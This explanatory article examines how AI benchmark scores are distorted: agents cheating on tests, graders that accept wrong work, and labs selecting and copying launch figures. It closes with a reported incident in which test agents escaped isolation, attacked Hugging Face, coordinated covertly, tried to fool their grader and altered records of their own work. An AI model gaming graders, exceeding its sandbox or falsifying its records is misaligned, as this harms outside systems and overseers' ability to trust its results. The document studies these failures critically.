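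Shao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese company Tencent, audited 2,385 records of attempts across 15 agentic benchmarks. They found agents exploiting exposed answers or similar openings in 67.0 per cent of the records from one science benchmark and in 66.7 per cent of the tasks in another, AutoLab. One AutoLab task asked for an efficient sorting procedure and referred to a publicly documented best solution. The agent submitted that solution without searching for one itself and got full marks. It broke no rule, but its score is weak evidence that it could have designed the procedure.

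### Graders that accept wrong work and reject right work

A faulty grader can give credit to an agent that does no work. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its tasks ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right response is to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 per cent.

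They found other cases while developing their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of things benchmark designers should verify, such as whether the agent can reach the answers and whether the grader accepts correct answers that are worded differently. An agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its grader tried too narrow a range of inputs. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cyber security benchmark, reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

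Faulty tests have also lowered scores. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a grader's unstated assumptions about how to format an answer lowered measured performance by 5.3 per cent. On WebArena, a test of using websites, limits on the number of requests stopped agents from finishing some tasks, while loose text matching in other tasks raised scores by 5.2 per cent. Because a single benchmark can contain both kinds of error, a plausible total score does not show that the grading is sound.

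In April 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight AI benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that without solving any tasks, the agent scored 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a test of using a computer.

The team grouped the weaknesses into seven types, which the news aggregator daily.dev lists. Some benchmarks did not isolate the agent from the grader, and some shipped the answers with the tests. Others ran or trusted material that the agent had supplied, used a language model as judge without protecting its instructions, matched text too loosely, or had errors in the scoring rules. Good software engineering can fix all of these. The results show what a grader would have accepted from an agent built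 to fool it, not that any lab earned its published score this way.

### Three time horizons for one model

An evaluator who catches a model cheating still has to decide how to count the attempt, and that decision can affect the result more than anything else in the measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks.

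METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
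|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh, while counting it as success assumes that Sol could have done all of them. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

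METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### CheatBench

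*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, is designed to directly measure agents' tendency to cheat. It gives agents hard assignments in ten categories, with a way to cheat planted in most of them. In one, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The photo's data mention a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the mention is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. The instructions make clear that the agent should do the work itself, for example by presenting the task as a contest or a job interview, but usually do not forbid the shortcut.

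In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 failed seven checks and searched for a colleague's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, but opened the file in its next action.

Each agent's overall score is the average of its ten category scores. For nine categories, the score is the share of attempts or tasks in which the agent tried to cheat. The tenth, sycophancy, measures how far the model shifts a forecast towards the user's opinion. The percentages below are the overall scores and the scores for three of the categories.

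| Model | Overall | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 75 | 94 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 52 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 98 | 40 | 5 |
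| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 55 | 15 |

Scores vary widely between models, and a new model changed the range within weeks. When the Center first released its results, before it had tested Opus 5.5, scores ranged from 48.2 per cent for Astra to 81.5 per cent for Grok 4.6, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). Scores vary just as widely between categories. In software engineering, cheating means seeking out the existing fix for a fault, which is the behaviour Cursor measured. Both GPT-6 models scored 0 in that category, although Sol's overall score was 72. For a buyer who wants a coding agent, the software engineering score matters more than the average.

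The harness and the wording of the task also matter. Phan and colleagues ran six models in their makers' harnesses and in Terminus-2. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 went from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent, excluding sycophancy, while Astra barely changed (51.7 and 49.2). In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when they asked for a demonstration of chess ability against other players instead of a win against the best chess algorithms. So when a prompt seems to invite outside help, a model that reads it reasonably can appear to cheat.

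On a matched set of tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, found fewer of the planted clues and were less likely to act on the ones they found. Greater skill at searching a workspace explains the first difference but not the second. Training that rewarded shortcuts could explain the second, but CheatBench tests finished models, so it can't show how they acquired the habit.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. A high score does not measure how inflated a model's published results are, because most real benchmarks do not leave a clue to the answer in the workspace. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, later ran a different test with 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8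 Flash. Astra's rate is far below the 47 per cent that its predecessor scored on CheatBench, but the gap does not measure an improvement because both the models and the scenarios differ.

### Blocking look-ups and reading transcripts

Labs can argue that a flawed benchmark need not inflate the scores they publish, because they can block look-ups, read the records of what the model did and discard passes it did not earn. Some labs take such steps. Shao and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Z.ai used fixed rules and a language-model judge to catch hacks while training and testing its coding model, GLM-5.2. Anthropic screens SWE-bench results for signs of memorised answers and disclosed with Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some of the problems. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from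 project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) manually reviews transcripts from the capability evaluations it publishes, and found that every model in a study of cyber security tasks had tried to cheat. According to the National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*, AISI also said that, to the best of its knowledge, no model had cheated undetected in the results it reported. This is the strongest form of the defence, since it accepts that cheating is common and claims only that reviewers removed it. But it covers only AISI's own tests, and labs do not generally release the transcripts outsiders would need to check theirs.

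Careful review is difficult to replace with easier methods. When AISI asked models about going out of bounds, they acknowledged it and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also used a language model to monitor attempts, but treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

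Instructions not to cheat help but don't solve the problem. Kouremetis's strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency well, but in his team's tests Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a similar reminder.

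A drop in detected cheating among future models would also be hard to interpret. Sol cheated openly, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR would want evidence that they had not just become better at avoiding detection, and it says pre-release testing cannot provide that evidence.

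## How labs select and describe their results

Without access to transcripts, most people judge a new model by the table in its launch announcement. The lab chooses the benchmarks, rival models and settings for that table and writes the accompanying claims.

### Four launches in three days

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model with a DeepSWE score between 1 and 3 September 2026. Epoch AI describes this benchmark, from the data company Datacurve, as 113 long software tasks written from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Agents work without internet access, and the graders check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. Look-ups and contamination should therefore distort DeepSWE scores less than they distorted SWE-bench scores.

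| Model | Launch score (%) | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | Anthropic's own test |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7 | Google's table; Datacurve's leaderboard has 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | OpenAI's table; Datacurve's leaderboard has the same figure |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4 | Meta's own test |

Marie, who compared the four announcements, warns that these numbers do not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard. Datacurve runs every model four times in the same basic harness. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a list that records who ran each test, confirms the Datacurve figures for Astra and Gemini. But Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) notes that the highest of the four scores was missing from Datacurve's leaderboard on 4 September.

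Fable 5.1's last place may be due more to Anthropic's test setup than to the model. LLM Reference lists a score of 68.8 that Anthropic measured itself, dated 24 July. The entry does not name the model, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that day. Google and Meta both reported a score of 74.0 for Opus 5, from Datacurve's leaderboard. If the 68.8 is for Opus 5, the model scored 5.2 points lower in Anthropic's setup than in Datacurve's. A similar difference would account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the other three. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, called Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release "by a healthy margin".

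The tables also contain many figures that the lab did not measure. Google and Meta say so in their methodology notes. Google states that it took Opus 5's score on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement a day earlier. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row repeats four numbers from Anthropic's table (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3) and adds Google's 19.1 for Gemini. Marie considers this strong evidence that OpenAI took the numbers from the other labs, though some of the matches could also come from a public leaderboard that several labs used.

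Labs can introduce small errors when they copy scores. OpenAI and Google reported a DeepSWE score of 72.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists it as 73.0. Datacurve's website shows whole percentages, so Meta probably copied a rounded 73 and added a decimal place.

Marie objects when a lab compares its own carefully tuned result with an older or lower-effort score for a competitor. He does not object to copying scores in general, and quoting a rival's published score can be fairer than running its model in an unfamiliar harness.

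### One model, two scores

Several of these tables gave very different results for Claude Opus 5. On AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business tasks across several applications, Meta reported a score for Opus 5 nearly twice the one Anthropic reported.

| Model | AutomationBench, Anthropic's table (%) | AutomationBench, Meta's table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | not included |
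| Muse Spark 1.3 | not included | 49.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 in Anthropic's table, and Opus 5 narrowly beat Muse Spark in Meta's, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is the stronger of the two new models. A buyer who compared only the new models' scores would instead see Muse Spark 18 points ahead. OpenAI reported 41.4 per cent for Astra, which is more than double Sol's score in Anthropic's table but below Sol's score in Meta's.

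The two tables probably used different benchmark versions, harnesses or budgets. They share only two models, and the gap is 23.4 points for Opus 5 and 27.1 for Sol, so a reader can't convert one set of scores into the other by adding a fixed number of points. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined two cases of linking versions of a test through models tested on both, and estimated that researchers would need roughly 23 to 31 shared models to detect a 10 per cent distortion in the scale.

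On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 scored 75.4 per cent in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3 in Meta's. Tabbit's *Google official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* reports that Google labelled its row as partial credit "with batch tool enabled". Meta's score also includes partial credit, but its table does not mention the batch tool, and that tool might explain some of the difference. Meta also published scores without partial credit, on which Opus 5 fell to 31.4 per cent. Opus 5 led Muse Spark by 1.4 points with partial credit but trailed it by 0.6 without. Because Meta published both sets of scores, readers could see that the order depends on the scoring rule. Meta's table also shows Opus 5 ahead on six of the nine benchmarks with scores for both models, counting OSWorld with partial credit.

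Safeguards can also give one model two scores. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a restricted group. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 60.9, with Astra between them at 57.7. GMagazine praised Anthropic for disclosing how much the safeguards lowered the score. Fable's score is more relevant to most customers, but Mythos's is more relevant to assessing what the underlying model could do if misused.

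### When a lead is larger than chance

Even with identical setups, a score varies by chance. If a model solves 75 per cent of 500 tasks, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is √2 times as large, or 2.7 points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or 5.4 points. A 3-point lead on such a benchmark could easily be luck.

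DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the same calculation gives a standard error of 4.1 points for one run of each task and a margin of 11.3 points for the difference between two models. Datacurve runs each task four times, which averages out some of an agent's inconsistency but does not add tasks. Four runs would halve the margin to 5.7 points if a model had the same 75 per cent chance on every task, but would leave it at 11.3 if the model always solved the same tasks and failed the rest. The true margin lies between those limits.

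This is too pessimistic for models that take the same test, because tasks that both solve or both fail do not affect the difference. What matters is the number of tasks, $d$, that one model solves and the other does not. With $n$ tasks in total and a small lead, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

Two unrelated models that each solve 75 per cent of 500 tasks would differ on about 188 of them, which gives the 2.7 points above. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so they differ on fewer. If they differed on only 50, the margin would shrink from 5.4 points to 2.8. On DeepSWE, differing on 15 tasks would give a margin of 6.7 points.

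Small leads on a small test can also be due to chance. If two equally good models attempt each DeepSWE task once, either is equally likely to be the winner on a task that only one of them solves. The chance that the same model wins all of five such tasks is 6.25 per cent, and for six it is 3.1 per cent. A lead must therefore be at least six tasks, or 5.3 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Muse Spark led Astra by 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks, and the top three models were all within two tasks of each other.

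Averaging several runs can reveal smaller differences, but Datacurve's runs also vary. Its *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports margins from ±1 to ±6 points, depending on the model. When Datacurve updated the benchmark to version 1.1, it retested ten combinations of model and effort level. Their scores changed by between −3.8 and +9.1 points, and seven changed by more than the 1.7 points that later separated the top three. Chance explains only part of these changes, because Datacurve had also changed the grading and repaired some tasks.

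Datacurve built DeepSWE partly because the leaders on older coding benchmarks were so close that their confidence intervals often overlapped, according to Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. By September, the leaders on DeepSWE were just as hard to separate.

Outsiders can run the paired comparison for many models because Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page publishes results for 68 test subjects on each of the 113 tasks, but they can't run it for a score that a lab has announced only as a total. Such scores became common at the top of the rankings. In LLM Reference's November list, Meta reported the top two scores itself, Google reported the third, and the highest score listed as run by Datacurve is eighth.

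Some leads are large enough to trust. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, 23.6 points ahead of Opus 5 at 29.0. According to GMagazine, Anthropic published standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, which makes the lead easy to check. Even if both models had the larger error, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference would be about 12.5 points, well below the lead.

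### Publishing the best of many tries

A lab that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result adds a bias that margins of error don't account for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined this on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard for general conversation, which ranks models by visitors' votes. LMArena let companies test unreleased models anonymously, and the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the leaderboard.

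If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. On an ordinary benchmark with 500 tasks and an average score of 75 per cent, that is almost 4 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest of 27 ratings would on average be about 13 points too high. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

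In its reply, LMArena said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that it published scores only for models a company went on to release. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, adds about 11 points, which fits the calculation above, and said that new votes after release would reduce this gain. LMArena also objected, fairly, that variants can differ in real quality. A company that picks the better of two models has improved its product, even if luck still inflates the winner's score.

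The researchers wanted LMArena to stop companies from withdrawing scores and to limit private variants, for example to three. With three equally strong variants, the expected gain from picking the highest score is about 0.85 standard errors, or 5 points on the scale above.

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an LMArena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model the public could download. The downloadable model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Most of the difference probably came from tuning the experimental version to please voters, since a 13-point bonus from luck could not explain such a large fall.

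LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and changed its rules to require fairer and more reproducible testing. It later began marking scores from pre-release tests as preliminary until the released model had received enough new votes. Meta denied that it had trained on test sets. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

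The same arithmetic applies to a launch table that reports the best of several effort settings. If six settings are equally good, the best score should exceed their true level by about 1.3 standard errors. If a margin of ±2 on DeepSWE is a 95 per cent interval, one standard error is about 1 point, so the best score overstates the true level by about 1.3 points, as much as Muse Spark's lead over Astra.

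OpenAI appears to have switched from the maximum effort setting to the best-scoring one between the draft and final versions of Astra's launch announcement. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9. Those figures match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, respectively, in the same harness. The change makes little difference to how capable Astra appears. OpenAI also cut the hallucination rate on its launch page from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then restored the first figure. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, blamed the shifting numbers on benchmaxxing, though an editing mistake could also explain the change to the hallucination rate.

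### From scores to claims

Labs often claim more in the text than their tables support. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. Google's table, as reproduced by Vellum, shows Gemini 0.3 points behind Opus 5 and 1.0 ahead of Sol, and one point is about one task. A safer claim would have been that Gemini matched those models at a much lower cost.

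Google described the same model more cautiously in a safety document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no "material increases in performance" over Gemini 3.7 Flash in the areas covered by Google's safety framework, which include cyber attack. The launch post credits the model's coding gains partly to "rigorous training" in cyber security and advertises a special version that finds and repairs software flaws. Both documents could be accurate, because writing better code and patching flaws are not the same as attacking a system. But a customer who read only the launch post and a safety regulator who read only the safety document would form different ideas of how much had changed.

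OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its DeepSWE score was 1.4 points above Sol's and 1.3 below the one Meta had published the day before. The announcement also described Astra as the world's most intelligent model. According to Vellum, Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and two other Anthropic models. Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, and its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* put Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53. Neither version supports a clear lead for Astra, and the revision shows that combined scores depend on which tests they include.

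At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to "about this model". Much of the coverage left out his hedges. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI labs use, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece, said that OpenAI had never made that claim, which is hard to reconcile with Brockman's remarks.

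OpenAI's announcement quoted Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, praising Astra as the best model the foundation had tested. In the foundation's own post, Kamradt explained why it would not call Astra AGI, writing that it had said from the start that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules, so they leave out much of what makes real situations hard.

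Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They note that this is close to the definition in OpenAI's founding charter. By that definition, results on office work should count for more than results on puzzle games. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol on GDPval-AA v2, which tests workplace tasks from 44 occupations. One benchmark can't rule out AGI, but a lab that says its model may be AGI should show how well it does the kind of work its own definition describes.

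### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

Labs also make claims about how much of their research AI now does, and outsiders can hardly check these claims. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company said that people still supervised this work and that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

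Anthropic reported in its system card, the document in which it reports its safety tests, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. That finding is compatible with the 26 per cent figure, even though the figure sounds like a sign of a dramatic speed-up. Suppose that Claude's 26 per cent were a share of working time, that Claude did its part instantly, and that everything else took as long as before. Research would then take 74 per cent of the original time, making it 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly.

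The true effect could be larger, because Claude may also speed up the work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude mostly leads extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Rating who leads a task does not distinguish these cases. Ratings by Claude models could also share a bias in Claude's favour, and a blind comparison with ratings by people would help show the size of any such bias.

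Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the measure along with its weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues argue that the automation of AI research is the most relevant early indicator of rapid capability gains. They add that a lab may not want to be the only one to share such figures, because it fears losing ground to competitors or attracting regulators. They suggest that labs agree on common measurements, either voluntarily or through government. Common definitions would let outsiders compare one lab's 26 per cent with another's figure, which they currently can't do.

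## How rewards for cheating contributed to the Hugging Face break-in

Cheating on a benchmark usually does no harm beyond a misleading score. In July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was using to measure their skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

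The main evidence about the causes of the break-in comes from two OpenAI publications, a technical report from August 2026 and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI attributes it to several conditions that occurred together, including training that had sometimes rewarded cheating.

### Rewarded copying and probing

An agent is supposed to pass an ExploitGym task by using one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. The agents in July looked for other ways to pass. To find out whether they had learned to do this in training, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the private reasoning, actions and answers from millions of earlier attempts.

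In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a weakness that let it reach the library's code, and it copied the code into its answer. In its reasoning it noted a possible "grading integrity issue", then decided that it just needed to solve the task. The copy earned a high reward, so the training made this behaviour more likely.

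Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment until it found that its browser had administrator rights, then used them to change the time directly. This met the literal requirement and also earned a reward, although the agent had not copied an answer and nobody had offered it this method.

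OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of systems outside the task became more common over a run that helped to produce the research model. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history, as models had done on SWE-bench. OpenAI points out that finding a shortcut is sometimes what an agent should do, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise in training.

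Training on a task with no honest solution is especially likely to teach a model to cheat. Suppose a model attempts such a task eight times, with the attempts weighted as in the Sphinx example. If all eight fail, the training changes nothing. If seven fail honestly and one passes by cheating, the average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets a weight of +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. The model can therefore learn only cheating from the task. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it admits that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

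Training also affected how the agents dealt with one another. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left notes for each other in shared systems, and this was reinforced too. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over one run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model was also trained while agents were already using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When its agents set up another message board in July, they were repeating something close to what had happened in training.

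OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the research model's behaviour in the test.

### Unsolved tasks and long budgets

ExploitGym contained many tasks that gave the agents a reason to cheat. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700).

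Some people in the RL environment trade require that a model solve each task at least occasionally, which would have screened out these tasks. Benchmark designers have a reason to keep tasks that no current model can solve, because they leave room to measure better models later. But someone then has to establish that a person could solve them, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible.

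OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning effort than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The agents rarely gave up, and those that worked longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Some increase would occur even if an agent never became more reckless, because longer work gives it more chances to misbehave, just as retries give it more chances to raise its score. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of starting to misbehave in each hour of work, the chance that it does so at some point is about 10 per cent over 10 hours and 63 per cent over 100. OpenAI reports that agents often turned to riskier methods as they worked, so the hourly chance probably rose as well.

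### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI's customers normally use its models in a production harness, with instructions that encourage the models to stay within bounds. Other software blocks dangerous requests, and a second model can review risky actions before they run. OpenAI had switched off the filters for cyber attacks to measure the models' full ability, and had not extended the other protections to all its internal tests.

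After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" in the production harness with the production instructions. By comparison, Kouremetis's strictest warning against cheating reduced cheating only about fourfold.

The figure comes from preliminary experiments, and OpenAI gives the ratio without the two rates behind it. The report also describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. Still, a drop close to this size means that the same trained model can behave very differently depending on its setup, so the training alone did not make the break-in inevitable.

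Improving the setup doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so OpenAI also plans to train with more graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for correctly reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A partial reward for stopping can still favor cheating. In the eight-attempt example, suppose seven agents stop and get 0.5 each, while one cheats undetected and gets 1. The average is 0.5625, so relative to the average the cheat still gets +0.44 and each honest stop gets −0.06. Giving full marks for stopping would remove the cheat's advantage, but it would also teach a model to abandon hard tasks unless the grader knew which ones were really broken, which can be difficult to establish for tasks like ExploitGym's.

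### Were the agents after the answers or the grader?

Three outside researchers investigated the July events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Their investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all their data came from 7 July or later.

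OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full private reasoning, as well as 1.2 million entries from the message board. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity, so they asked for more. They estimate that the final set covered a bit over 90 per cent. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

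The team took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. A greater weakness is that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, to analyse far more material than they could read themselves. They caught it making errors and describing misconduct too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

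About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and Sol for the rest. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to make the grader pass them. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw.

The agents had read ExploitGym's research paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to deceive it instead of submitting the flags. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find details of the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so, as the investigators understand it, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags straight away.

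OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation on 21 July, writing that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In its August post, OpenAI still treats the search for solutions as a main cause, but adds that reasoning about the grader kept many agents attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct flag. OpenAI and the investigators agree on much of what happened but differ on which aim mattered more.

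Wijk and colleagues had software classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The software found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in task solutions or other agents' work, so at least 86 were interested in both. It classed understanding or reaching the grader as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they consider the two motives hard to separate. For instance, an agent that wanted records of earlier attempts might have been looking for an answer or for clues about how the grader had judged it.

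Hiding the answers, as Cursor did with SWE-bench's published fixes, would stop an agent from copying them, but these agents could already produce the flags. To stop them, OpenAI would have had to remove the impossible tasks, contain the agents more securely, or train them not to try to fool a grader.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own attempts, because the results might help others, so seeking a higher score for themselves does not explain everything the agents did. The classifier found a wish to help peers in 21 of the 100 agents. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of communicating without permission began with their training on teamwork. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this training might also explain why agents followed each other's requests, but the investigators did not look into it.

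The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task might be impossible and other agents had already joined in. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed interest in altering the record of their own work, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. In the reasoning the investigators saw about this, the agents' target was always the automated grader, not people.

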